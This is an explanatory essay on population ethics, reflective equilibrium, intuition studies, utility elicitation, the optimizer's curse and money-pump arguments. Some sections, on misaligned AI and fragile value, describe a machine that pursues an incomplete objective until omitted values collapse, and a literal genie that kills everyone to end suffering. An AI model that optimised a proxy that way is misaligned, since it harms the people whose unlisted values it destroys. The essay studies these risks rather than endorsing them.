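To see the conflict, suppose that a million people at 100 are the excellent population in the first condition, and that lives at 3 or below are barely worth living. Raise the million to 101 and add a very large number of people at 1. The condition about adding people implies that the result is no worse. Then put everyone at 2. If the added group is large enough, the condition about inequality implies that this is no worse either. Finally, raise everyone from 2 to 3, which is an improvement. The huge population at 3 is therefore better than the original million at 100, which the first condition rules out.

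This result is stronger than Parfit's because it doesn't depend on whether two million people at 70 are worse than a million at 100. Someone who disagrees with Parfit's readers about that comparison may still accept all four conditions.

Familiar formulas avoid the conflict only by breaking a condition or leading to other conclusions that are hard to accept. Ranking populations by total welfare leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Ranking them by average welfare avoids it, but sometimes ranks adding one person in agony above adding many happy people. Suppose a population has a million people at 100. Adding a million people at 80 would lower the average to 90, while adding one person in agony at −1,000 would lower it only to about 99.999.

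Clara could escape the circle by staying undecided, but Eckersley proves that anyone who escapes such a circle this way must leave at least two of its comparisons open. If Clara is unsure only about how A compares with A+, her judgements that A is better than B and B is better than A+ still imply that A is better than A+. In Parfit's case, she could consistently prefer B to A+ and have no view about how either compares with A.

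### Fitting a curve to intuitions

Clara learns from the theorem that she can't keep all four conditions, but not which one to give up, because removing any of them can remove the contradiction. Michael Huemer accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. The writer Scott Alexander is more tempted to deny that adding people with lives worth living is always harmless, though he would also be content to keep the happy population and stop arguing.

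Philosophers disagree about whether to trust general principles or judgements about particular cases when the two conflict. Lerner and Leslie (2013) argue against favouring principles by default, because people often accept false generalisations. For example, many people agree that all ducks lay eggs, though male ducks don't. People might accept a moral principle in the same way, without having thought of the exceptions.

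Carlsmith compares the usual method in ethics to fitting a curve to points on a graph. A scientist whose measurements lie roughly along a straight line will usually draw that line rather than a wiggly curve through every point, because she thinks the underlying relationship is simple and her measurements contain errors. Philosophers do something similar when they accept a simple principle and reject the few intuitions that conflict with it.

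If no moral truth exists apart from what people care about, setting aside some intuitions to keep a moral theory simple needs a different defence. Carlsmith asks why someone who thinks there is no such truth shouldn't follow every intuition, however complicated the resulting theory. For a person trying to learn her own values, part of the answer is that her intuitions can still be noisy. They may depend on things she considers irrelevant, such as which question she heard first.

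### Do philosophers' intuitions depend on the order of the questions?

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this by giving philosophers and other people pairs of moral cases in different orders. People who saw Switch first tended to accept diverting the vehicle and then reject pushing. Those who saw Push first also tended to reject pushing, but then tended to judge Switch more harshly, perhaps to be consistent. The order affected the philosophers about as much as everyone else.

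The order also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers accepted. At the end of the experiment, 62% of those who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. When the researchers also varied the order of a pair of cases about moral luck, the figures were 70% and 28%. Schwitzgebel concluded that many philosophers had chosen principles to justify judgements influenced by the order, instead of judging the cases by principles they already held.

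In the 2015 study, the average rating of Switch was 3.2 when people saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it after Push or Drop. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated both cases in their pair the same when Switch came first, compared with 56% when it came second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to think about other versions of each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering, but this didn't reduce the effect of order. Philosophers who said they already had stable opinions about these cases were no less affected.

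Wording also affected participants' choices between saving some people for certain and taking a gamble that might save everyone or no one. When the options were described by how many people would die, 79% of philosophers gambled, compared with 32% when the same options were described by how many would be saved.

But the 2015 study didn't confirm the most worrying result, that the order of cases changes philosophers' principles. In that study, 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. However, only 66 philosophers were both unfamiliar with such research and tested under conditions close to those of the original experiment, which is too few to rule out the earlier effect. Their views on a different principle, about harming someone face to face, did depend on whether they had seen Push or Drop. So the order of cases can clearly shift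 philosophers' judgements about some cases, but it's less clear how often it also shifts their principles.

Experts may do better with other kinds of irrelevant detail. Horvath and Wiegmann tested five framing effects in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. In one case, a man could divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Non-philosophers agreed less with diverting it when the question mentioned the fisherman's death instead of the swimmers' survival, but the wording had no significant effect on moral philosophers. However, the wording of gambles with people's lives affected both groups, and the difference between the groups across all five cases wasn't statistically significant.

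Intuitions still have some value despite these effects. In both orders, participants in the 2015 study rated pushing worse on average than diverting the vehicle, and the order mainly changed how much worse. Similarly, people in the experiments on arbitrary prices were sure that a keyboard was better than a trackball, but unsure how much to pay for it.

### Conflicts that don't go away

In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, Knobe (2021) argued from a large body of newer research that intuitions vary much less than early experiments suggested. He had expected the opposite and said he couldn't explain the result. Stephen Stich and Edouard Machery dispute his account of differences between demographic groups, and in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (2023) they called an earlier version of it seriously mistaken.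 In his reply, *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe accepted that groups sometimes differ significantly but argued that even the studies cited against him show surprisingly similar patterns.

Similar patterns across groups are only indirect evidence that any one person's intuitions last. Knobe analysed a large international survey that asked whether people could have free will if everything they did was determined in advance. About 47% said yes and 53% said no. If every participant had answered by tossing a coin, every country would have shown much the same split, even though nobody had a lasting opinion. To rule this out, researchers need to ask the same people again.

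Knobe also points out that someone's intuitions can be perfectly stable and still conflict. We can illustrate his example, from The Experimental Philosophy Blog, with two equally drunk drivers, one of whom hits a child while the other gets home safely. The driver who got home seems to deserve fairly little blame, and the one who hit the child seems to deserve a lot. But it also seems that luck alone can't change how much blame they deserve. Knobe has all three intuitions whatever situation he is in.

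Clara could reduce the effects of order by considering the same cases on several days in different orders and averaging her answers, as a scientist does with noisy measurements. Averaging wouldn't help with the drunk drivers, because if she has all three intuitions every day, she will still have to decide which to give up.

### Can an argument change what people think and do?

In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) tested whether one case could change people's belief in a principle. One group first considered whether a doctor should kill a patient and use his organs to save five others, which hardly anyone accepts. That group and a control group then rated how far they agreed that, in life-or-death situations, people should always take "whatever means necessary to save the most lives". The first group agreed less, by about 0.8 standard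 deviations.

Only 67 of the 195 participants returned about six hours later, but the difference among those who did was still about 0.6 standard deviations. Their first answers didn't differ significantly from the dropouts'. The rating scale had no numbers or marks, so participants couldn't easily copy their earlier answers.

This looks like a small example of reflective equilibrium, in which people kept their judgement about a case and weakened the principle that conflicted with it. Their values may not have changed. Few people who agree that we should do whatever saves the most lives are thinking of murdering patients, just as few people who agree that all ducks lay eggs are thinking of male ducks. The case may just have shown them that the principle was a poor summary of what they already believed.

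Arguments can also affect behaviour. In a 2020 study, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to learn about the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read an article, could watch a video, and took part in a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then compared campus restaurant food receipts for 495 of the students.

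Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that studied meat and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

The receipts are good evidence that the students weren't just telling their teachers what they wanted to hear. But the researchers couldn't tell which part of the class had made the difference. A student who already cared about animals might have bought fewer burgers because she learned how farms treat them, which would have changed only her beliefs. Another might have done so because she came to give animals more weight, and a third because she copied classmates who spoke well in the discussion.

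### Does reflection lead to one answer?

Even if Clara's judgements were free of noise, she might be able to make them consistent in more than one way. Rawls accepted that a person might have no unique equilibrium, and that both her starting judgements and the course of her reflection could affect where she ends up. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, built a formal model that makes it possible to study this question. A person in the model has a set of judgements and a theory, and each combination of the two gets a score:

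score = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

Account measures how closely the theory's implications match her current judgements. Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply a great deal. Faithfulness measures how many of her original judgements she has kept. The weights a, s and f add up to 1.

She first picks the theory that scores highest with her current judgements, then the judgements that score highest with that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that she always stops, because there are only finitely many combinations and no step lowers her score. But she doesn't always stop at the best combination. Suppose Clara is deciding whether to keep her judgement that A is better than B, and the scores are as follows.

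| Theory | Keeps the judgement | Gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of life comes first | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| More total welfare is better | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If she starts by keeping the judgement, the theory that puts quality first scores higher. With that theory, keeping the judgement still scores higher, so she stops at 0.7. She would reach 0.9 by changing both at once, but the procedure only lets her change one at a time. Beisbart and colleagues prove that if account has a weight of 0 or 1, the stopping point is always a best combination. They leave open when this holds for other weights.

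The result can also depend on the weights. Suppose a simple theory scores 0.6 for account and 0.9 for systematicity, while a more complicated one scores 0.9 and 0.5, and both keep all of Clara's original judgements. If account has a weight of 0.5 and systematicity 0.3, the complicated theory wins by 0.80 to 0.77. If those weights are swapped, the simple theory wins by 0.83 to 0.72. Choosing the weights is like deciding how smooth a curve should be, and Clara can't work them out from her judgements about cases.

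Later simulations suggest that reflection narrows disagreement without removing it. In a 2023 study based on this model, Andreas Freivogel found that reflection increased agreement between people who started with different views, but didn't lead them all to the same view. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model in which every individual is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but found it surprisingly difficult to get a community to converge on a small number of equilibria. One person's starting judgements probably differ less from day to day than those of different people do, but if they change with the order in which she considers cases, she too could reach different equilibria.

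### Finding values or forming them

Carlsmith is suspicious of the idea that a person's reflective values are already hidden inside her, though reaching reflective equilibrium may feel like discovering what she believed all along. He points out that when her preferences conflict, each is a real preference rather than a slip, so giving one up means losing something she cared about. If Clara decides that B is better than A, she may have settled the question without discovering an existing answer.

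We could test whether a principle describes something that was already true of Clara by checking whether it predicts judgements she hasn't made yet. Suppose a friend works out the principle that best fits her judgements about twenty cases, then asks her about twenty new ones without telling her the principle. If it predicts her answers well, it probably describes something about her that existed before. If it fits only the original cases, it is like a wiggly curve that passes through every point but misses the next one. The friend has to keep the principle secret because Clara might otherwise accept it and simply apply it to the new cases.

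Carlsmith doubts that people should choose principles for how well those principles predict their judgements, since people can make predictable moral mistakes. This objection is fair when Clara is deciding how to live, but here she is trying to find out what she already cares about. Even so, she shouldn't count every predictable reaction as a value. Her friend could probably predict that she will judge a killing more harshly if the killer touches the victim, and she might regard that reaction as a bias.

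The test works less well for Parfit's populations, because no consistent ranking can predict all of Clara's judgements about them. She could instead work through the arguments several times, months apart and in different orders. If she gave up the same judgement each time, that would be some evidence that she had always cared about it less than the others, though she might just be remembering her previous answer. If she gave up a different one each time without having learned anything new, she probably had no settled ranking of A and B for the arguments to reveal.

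## How closely can people approximate their own utility function?

Someone who has worked out what she cares about still needs numbers before she can compare gambles by expected utility. Decision analysts, who advise people and companies on difficult choices, get these numbers by asking clients to make simple imaginary choices. They then use the numbers to evaluate real options that are too complicated to judge directly.

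### The standard gamble

Analysts call the method that put Maria's teaching post at 0.7 the standard gamble. Few people can say straight away which probability would make them indifferent, so an analyst would narrow it down. He would set the museum, the best job Maria might get, at 1 and the call centre, the worst, at 0. Then he would offer her an imaginary choice between teaching for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of the museum and a 10% chance of the call centre. If she took the gamble, he would lower the chance of the museum to 50%. If she then preferred teaching, he would try 80%, 60% and so on until she had no preference. He would do the same for every other job, then ask some new questions to check that the numbers predicted her answers.

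With money, he can ask the question in either direction. Suppose the best outcome is £10,000 and the worst is nothing. He can fix the odds at 50% and ask what certain sum would be as good as the gamble. If Maria says £3,500, then

u(£3,500) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

He can instead fix the sum at £3,500 and ask Maria what chance of £10,000 would be as good. She should say 50%, because both questions concern the same point of indifference.

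Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) tested this in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* by asking people one kind of question and later a related question of the other kind. The answers were seriously inconsistent in all four experiments. Asking for a probability generally gave higher utilities, as if Maria now demanded a 60% chance and so gave £3,500 a utility of 0.6. Even if a 50% chance feels smaller to her than it is, that wouldn't explain the difference, because it should feel equally small both times.

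Random errors didn't explain the pattern either. Hershey and Schoemaker suggest that when an analyst names a guaranteed sum, people start to think of it as theirs. Maria would then see the gamble as risking £3,500 to gain another £6,500, and would want better odds because losses matter more to her than gains. As with the bets that people chose but priced lower, the form of the question affects the answer, and the theory gives no way to tell whether 0.5 or 0.6 is her real utility.

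*Lottery Equivalents* (McCord and de Neufville, 1986) describes further problems. The utilities depend on which odds the analyst uses, and mistakes can grow because he often bases one question on the answer to the previous one. If Maria should have said £4,000 instead of £3,500, a later question about an even chance of £3,500 or nothing uses the wrong sum. McCord and de Neufville propose comparing gambles only with other gambles. For example, if Maria is indifferent between a 50% chance of £3,500 and a 28% chance of £10,000, then half of u(£3,500) equals 0.28, so u(£3,500) is 0.56.

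This probably makes the numbers more consistent. In *Uncertainty Equivalents*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2010) found that expected utility described people's choices well when no option was close to certain, but failed for about 40% of people when one was. But Maria will sometimes have to decide whether to give up something certain. For those decisions, utilities that ignore her attachment to certainty are a better guide only if she thinks that attachment is a mistake.

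### Adding up several attributes

Jobs also differ in many ways at once, so rating their attributes is often easier than rating whole jobs. Maria can then multiply each attribute's score by its weight and add up the results, as Leila did for homes. An attribute's weight is how much it would matter to her to move from the worst level she might get to the best, so it depends on the range. Pay deserves a large weight if her offers run from £20,000 to £60,000, but a tiny one if they run from £30,000 to £31,000.

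Adding is legitimate only if the attributes matter independently of one another. This differs from the independence that Allais's questions test. According to a 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, if there are at least three attributes and no uncertainty, the main requirement is that Maria's trade-offs between some attributes don't depend on the levels of the others. For instance, if she would give up a week's holiday for another £2,000 when her commute is short, she should also do so when it's long.

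Gambles require something stricter. Suppose heads brings Maria high pay and long holidays, and tails brings low pay and short holidays. With another coin, heads brings high pay and short holidays, and tails brings low pay and long holidays. Both coins give her an even chance of high pay and an even chance of long holidays, so if her utilities simply add up, she is indifferent. But she might prefer the second coin because it guarantees her something good. An analyst can allow for this by adding a term for the combination:

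u = 0.7 × pay + 0.5 × holidays − 0.2 × pay × holidays

The first coin then has an expected utility of 0.5 and the second 0.6.

### How the task grows

These assumptions matter because the task is hopeless without them. Suppose Maria describes possible lives by ten features, such as having children or living near the sea, and each is either present or absent. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different lives, which she could rank without ties in 1,024! ways (1,024 × 1,023 × … × 1). A yes-or-no question about which of two lives she prefers can at best halve the number of rankings still possible. To be sure of finding her ranking, she therefore has to answer at least

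log₂(1,024!) ≈ 8,769

questions. At ten seconds each, that would take about 24 hours without a break. Even if she knew that every feature made a life better, she would need more than 6,000, since lives with equally many good features could still come in any order. With twenty features, and no such knowledge, the minimum rises to about 19 million. And all of this would give her only an order, without the numbers she needs for gambles.

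If each feature adds a fixed amount to utility, Maria needs only ten weights. She can find each one with a standard gamble, by comparing a life with only that feature to a gamble between having all ten and having none. The feature's weight is the probability of having all ten at which she is indifferent between the two options. The weights should sum to 1, so if they sum to 1.4, either her answers contain errors or the value of some features depends on which others she has.

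Additive weights can be very misleading when features interact. Suppose Maria would love a country cottage if she had a car but would feel trapped there without one. In the city, a car would be a slight nuisance. The table compares her utilities with the closest estimates that add a number for the home to a number for the car.

| Home and car | Maria's utility | Closest additive estimate |
|---|---|---|
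| Cottage with a car | 1.0 | 0.725 |
| City without a car | 0.6 | 0.325 |
| City with a car | 0.5 | 0.775 |
| Cottage without a car | 0.0 | 0.275 |

The estimates put the city with a car first, although Maria ranks it third. She could fix this by adding a number for the combination of cottage and car. But ten features form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and covering every combination takes 1,023 numbers, about as many as she would need to rate each life separately.

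Ten features may also be far too few. Yudkowsky argues in *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) that human values are too complicated to compress into a simple formula. For example, he says a mother's love for her daughter doesn't derive from any other value. He describes people who claim that a single principle, such as increasing complexity, covers everything that matters, and who defend it by saying that it would encourage mothers to love their children. That defence suggests that they really value the love, because someone who cared only about complexity would give up parental love for anything more complex.

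One reader of the essay still recommended writing down one's values in as few statements as possible and checking them against particular cases, much as in reflective equilibrium. Maria could use the exercise to find features missing from her list of ten.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Even if Maria's list is complete and her ratings are right on average, choosing the highest rating introduces a bias. Suppose she rates ten jobs that would be equally good for her, and each rating has an independent error from a bell curve centred on zero. The job she rates highest is probably one she overrated. On average, its rating will be 1.54 standard deviations too high, or about 15 points if her errors have a standard deviation of 10 points.

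James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It grows with the number of options. In their figures, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, the average excess is 0.56 standard deviations for two equally good options and 0.85 for three. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives about two standard deviations for thirty.

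Ben-Haim gives a short proof that the rating of the job Maria picks is never too low on average. That job's rating is at least as high as the truly best job's, or she wouldn't have picked it, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its rating minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best job's error. Since the best job's error averages zero, the error for the job she picks must average zero or more.

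The bias is smaller when the options differ in true value, because errors are less likely to decide the choice. In a 2007 correction to their original figures, Smith and Winkler find that with three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average excess is 0.54 standard deviations and people pick the best option 73% of the time. If the gaps are two standard deviations, the excess falls to 0.21 and people pick the best option 92% of the time. Errors that affect every option equally also do less harm. If Maria overestimates how much she enjoys working with children, and all ten jobs involve children, her ratings rise by the same amount and the same job still comes first.

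Among equally good jobs, disappointment is the only cost, since she couldn't have chosen better. The curse can lead to a bad decision when she compares the winner with something she knows well, such as her current job. It can also do so when she rates some jobs less reliably than others. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each rating towards what is typical, and to move unreliable ratings further:

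corrected rating = average + (true variance / (true variance + error variance)) × (rating − average)

Suppose the true values of jobs for Maria average 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10. She rates a job abroad at 80, with an error of 10, and a local job at 74, with an error of 5. Adjusting for these errors moves the first rating halfway to the average, to 65, and the second a fifth of the way, to about 69, so the local job is now ahead.

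Ben-Haim asks where the numbers in this correction are supposed to come from. Some can come from the ratings themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that another team published a similar remedy a year after Smith and Winkler, and that both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method estimates the typical value and spread of the options along with the value of each one. If Maria's ratings have a standard deviation of 14 and her errors have a standard deviation of 10, the true values must have a standard deviation of about 10, because 14² − 10² is 96 and the square root of 96 is about 10. She could estimate her errors by rating the same jobs again some weeks later, although this would miss any mistake she makes both times.

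Ben-Haim discusses an alternative that needs less information. Maria sets the lowest value she would accept, then picks the job whose rating could be most wrong, relative to its usual error, and still meet that minimum. If she requires 60 points, the job abroad meets it with an error of up to (80 − 60) / 10 = 2 times the usual size, and the local job with up to (74 − 60) / 5 = 2.8 times, so she takes the local job. If she requires 70, the figures are 1 and 0.8, so she goes abroad. Her choice depends on the minimum she sets, which is itself a judgement about what she values.

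### What happens to the things left out

Forgetting an attribute can do more damage than misjudging its weight. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a machine whose designer has told it about only some of the things she values. Because resources are limited, beyond a certain point the machine can increase one of these things only by reducing another. The paper's example is a website that recommends articles, but the same trade-off can arise in a person's life.

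Suppose Maria values pay, interesting work, friendship and health equally and wants the highest possible total score across the four. Her time and energy limit her to scores whose squares add up to at most 100, so each further point in any one of them takes more time and energy than the last. She starts with plenty of friendship and health but little pay or interesting work, then follows a plan that aims only at pay and interesting work.

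| Pay and interesting work (each) | Friendship and health (each) | The plan's score | Maria's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the plan helps Maria, because she has so little pay that gaining another point takes away hardly any friendship or health. Beyond the second row it makes her worse off, though its score keeps rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles anywhere, everything the plan omits ends up at its lowest possible level. The harm depends on how low that level is. Here it is zero, and Maria ends up about two points worse off than when she started. But they also prove that, however low a level we choose, the final result will be worse than that if something omitted can fall far enough and large enough changes in any direction are either impossible or undesirable.

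Small steps are much safer. Near the starting point, a higher score also means a better life, provided the plan covers the things that currently matter most to Maria relative to the resources they take, and gives nothing up needlessly. She could therefore follow it for a few months, notice what she is now short of, and revise it. If the plan could give things up needlessly, no step would be small enough to be safe, because it could ruin her health for a few extra pounds. Another solution is to hold everything the plan omits at its present level, so that any rise in the score is a real gain, but it is hard to protect things she has forgotten to list.

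### Is value fragile?

Yudkowsky goes further and argues from examples like this that human value is fragile, meaning that losing just one of several parts of it could make the whole future worthless. For instance, people who never got bored might spend eternity repeating one perfect experience. If people had no concern for contact with reality, they might all live in simulations. Machines without consciousness could carry on a flourishing civilisation that nobody experienced.

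Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, make a similar point about moral theories by imagining an all-powerful genie that takes instructions literally. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with the smallest possible minds, each repeating the same pleasant moment. If told to minimise suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If told to satisfy people's desires, it may rewire their brains so that they want only to lie on the ground, because that is easier than satisfying desires that conflict.

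Carlsmith looks for a general argument behind such examples. The best he finds is that a slightly wrong utility function may agree well with the right one over a limited range of options, but an extremely powerful optimiser searches a far wider range, where the two no longer agree. The option it picks may then be no better, by the right function, than one picked at random. Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight, because it doesn't explain when or why the functions would stop agreeing. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace, who objected that Yudkowsky's examples involve very particular kinds of small difference.

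Maria's case supports Grace's objection. Suppose her plan includes all four attributes but counts pay and interesting work twice as much as friendship and health. Even if she follows it to the very end, she gets about 19.0 out of a possible 20, compared with 14.1 when the plan leaves two attributes out. So large errors in the weights can do much less harm than omitting attributes. Other errors could still be serious. For example, if the plan ignored how quickly further pay becomes harder to get, she might sacrifice far too much for it.

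Carlsmith also points out that the fragility argument would apply to differences between people and to changes in one person's values. Some of his friends would welcome a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of life in a simulation, so their ideal future would be worthless by Yudkowsky's standards. Someone whose values shifted slightly after reading a book would have the same reason to fear her own later self. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, similarly objects that this reasoning would lead us to condemn almost any descendants who differ from us. Carlsmith thinks many other people's ideal futures would be far from worthless to him, but he leaves open how far people's values would agree after reflection.

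The genie example shows only that a few simple formulas would be disastrous if something with unlimited power followed them. The broader claim that every small error would be disastrous is weakest for people who have limited options and can change course.

### When crude weights are good enough

Most decisions are of this limited kind, and the psychologist Robyn Dawes found that crude weights often work well for them. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) compares several ways of predicting an outcome from a set of measures. The equal-weights method puts the measures on a common scale, reverses any where a high score is a bad sign, and adds them up. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes for three of his examples.

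| Outcome | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient is psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of graduate students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students in Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Predictions made with equal weights were more accurate than the judges' in every comparison, and in two they were also more accurate than predictions made with weights that researchers had fitted to part of the data. Weights fitted to few cases are unreliable, and Dawes reports that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per measure to do better than equal ones. Even random weights did about as well as models of the judges' own decisions, as long as each measure counted in the right direction.

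This works because quite different weights often produce similar rankings. If X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. Adding can also work when attributes interact. In a 1961 experiment by Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson, the value of an ellipse was ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for its size, shape and shade. Every term multiplies two attributes, but the simple sum i + j + k correlated at 0.97 with the true value. Maria's cottage is different because a car was good in the country and bad in the city, whereas a higher i, j or k never made an ellipse worse.

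Dawes mostly wrote about predictions that researchers can check, and nobody can check Maria's weights against her true utilities in the same way. But he also describes a dispute about values. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers which effects mattered and had ballistics experts rate the bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. They found a bullet that was more likely than the existing one to stop an attacker and less likely to cause serious injury, and the city adopted it. All but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet overall, and any sensible weights would have picked one of those eight.

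Choosing among those eight is harder, because a bullet that is better in one respect must be worse in another. Dawes notes that different weights reliably give similar results only when the attributes aren't negatively correlated. The correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y is 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated, 0.50 when their correlation is −0.5, and zero when it is −0.8. If Maria is looking for a flat, equal weights are good enough for discarding places that are small, noisy and expensive. Once every flat left is either large and far away or small and central, the choice depends on how much she cares about space compared with distance, and careful questions about her trade-offs are worth the effort.

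Better weights won't help if she forgot an attribute, and the risk grows with the number of flats she searches. Among ten flats recommended by a friend, the one with the highest total is probably pleasant. But if she left smell off her list and searches ten thousand online listings, the highest total may well go to a large, quiet, central flat that is cheap because it is next to a sewage works.

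## Does acting rationally require consistent values?

Careful questions about trade-offs help only people whose preferences are consistent enough to describe with weights, and many people's aren't. Decision theorists who think people should fix this usually argue on practical grounds that someone with inconsistent preferences can lose money and get nothing in return.

### Paying to go in a circle

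George Schumm's shopper preferred the first box of Christmas ornaments to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Suppose this shopper, Irene, owns box 1 and would pay up to £2 to replace any box with one she prefers. A trader charges her £1 each time to swap box 1 for box 3, box 3 for box 2, and box 2 for box 1. Irene preferred each new box to the one it replaced, but she now has the box she started with and £3 less. Decision theorists call this a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to a person but together leave her worse off by her own standards.

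Weaker preferences wouldn't protect Irene. Anyone who prefers one thing to another would give up something to get it, so the trader could still charge her a penny.

But if Irene knows about all three offers in advance, she can reason backwards from the last one. She would pay to swap box 2 for box 1, so accepting the second offer would leave her with box 1 again and £3 poorer. She would rather keep box 3, so she accepts the first trade and refuses the second. She has then paid £1 for a box she prefers to her original one.

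In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) accepts that foresight defeats the standard pump, but describes another that foresight doesn't defeat. This time the trader starts by offering to leave Irene alone for £1. If she refuses, he will offer to swap box 1 for box 2 at no charge. If she refuses that too, he will offer to swap box 1 for box 3, also at no charge. Once she accepts an offer, he makes no more.

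Irene would accept the last offer, box 3, because she prefers it to box 1. The offer before it is therefore in effect a choice between box 2 and box 3, and she would take box 2. So when the trader asks for £1 to go away, she is choosing between box 1 with £1 less and box 2. She prefers box 1 even at that price, so she pays. She knew from the start that she could keep box 1 for nothing by refusing three times.

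An earlier repair, in which the trader repeats any offer that Irene refuses, required her to assume that she would keep reasoning well even after making a mistake. Someone who has just made a mistake might doubt that. Gustafsson's version avoids the problem because each choice that Irene ought to make ends the trading. If her preferences stayed the same no matter how much she had paid, the trader could add earlier and more expensive offers until she was paying more than a million to keep her own box.

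### Sticking to a plan

Irene could decide at the outset to refuse every offer. But at the last offer, she can have box 3, which she prefers, and she has nothing more to fear from the trader. If she refuses, she acts against her own preference to follow a plan that no longer serves a purpose. If making the plan changes what she prefers, she avoids being exploited by giving up her circular preferences, which tends to support the view that they were the problem.

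She might instead care about keeping her resolutions. Then she could prefer keeping box 1 to breaking her resolution by taking box 3. Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about a plan for its own sake once the reasons for it no longer apply. He acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory, which matters because standard decision theory isn't supposed to criticise what people care about, and many sensible people take some pride in doing what they said they would.

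Someone can sometimes explain away circular preferences by describing the options more fully. Suppose a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences are circular unless staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering counts as a different outcome from staying at home when he could have visited Rome, because only the first makes him a coward.

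That seems a fair description of him, but without some limit on such descriptions, nobody could be inconsistent. Katja Grace describes this problem in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. People pay an airline to take them away from home and then bring them back, and the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted the trip. A creature that cared about whole histories in this way could want any sequence of actions. On that reading, Irene may simply enjoy swapping boxes.

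Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if a rational person could care about the difference. Under this rule, the reluctant mountaineer doesn't count as inconsistent, but most people like Irene still do. However, the rule requires us to judge which differences are worth caring about before we can tell whether someone is inconsistent.

### Paying to lock a switch

People who give the usual answers to Allais's questions are also vulnerable to a money pump. Yudkowsky describes one in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), using simpler numbers than Allais did. Suppose a man prefers $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a coin toss added. On heads he gets nothing, and on tails he gets whichever option he picked from the first pair.

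A switch records his choice, and it starts on the certain $1 million. Before the coin toss, he pays a penny to move it to the $5 million gamble, because he prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The coin comes up tails. He now has a choice between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and he prefers the certain million, so he pays another penny to move the switch back.

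If the man foresaw this, he wouldn't pay the first penny, so Gustafsson uses a different arrangement. The switch starts at the gamble, and the man may move it for free if the coin comes up tails. Before the toss, the trader offers to lock the switch for a penny. The man knows he would move it on tails, and he doesn't yet want it moved, so he pays. He could have had the same thing for nothing by leaving the switch alone.

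His payment looks less foolish than Irene's. People often pay to stop themselves from changing their minds, and Omar might well pay to make sure he waits for his 80 dollars. Still, someone who obeyed independence would never need to pay for the lock. Yudkowsky suggests the man should ask whether another $4 million would improve his life by at least a ninth as much as the first million. If it would, he should take the gamble in both questions. Otherwise, he should take it in neither.

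Gustafsson concedes that his argument for continuity relies on something close to a money pump, but not a true one. Someone who would not accept any risk of sudden death to get a second candy bar would pay a fixed sum to remove such a risk, however tiny. The trader who takes the money gives almost nothing in return, but does remove that tiny risk.

### When a dollar doesn't break the tie

Preferences can also fail to form a single ranking because some comparisons are missing. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) imagines someone who has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. She prefers neither, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change that, though adding a dollar to one of two pots of ten dollars each would make her prefer that pot.

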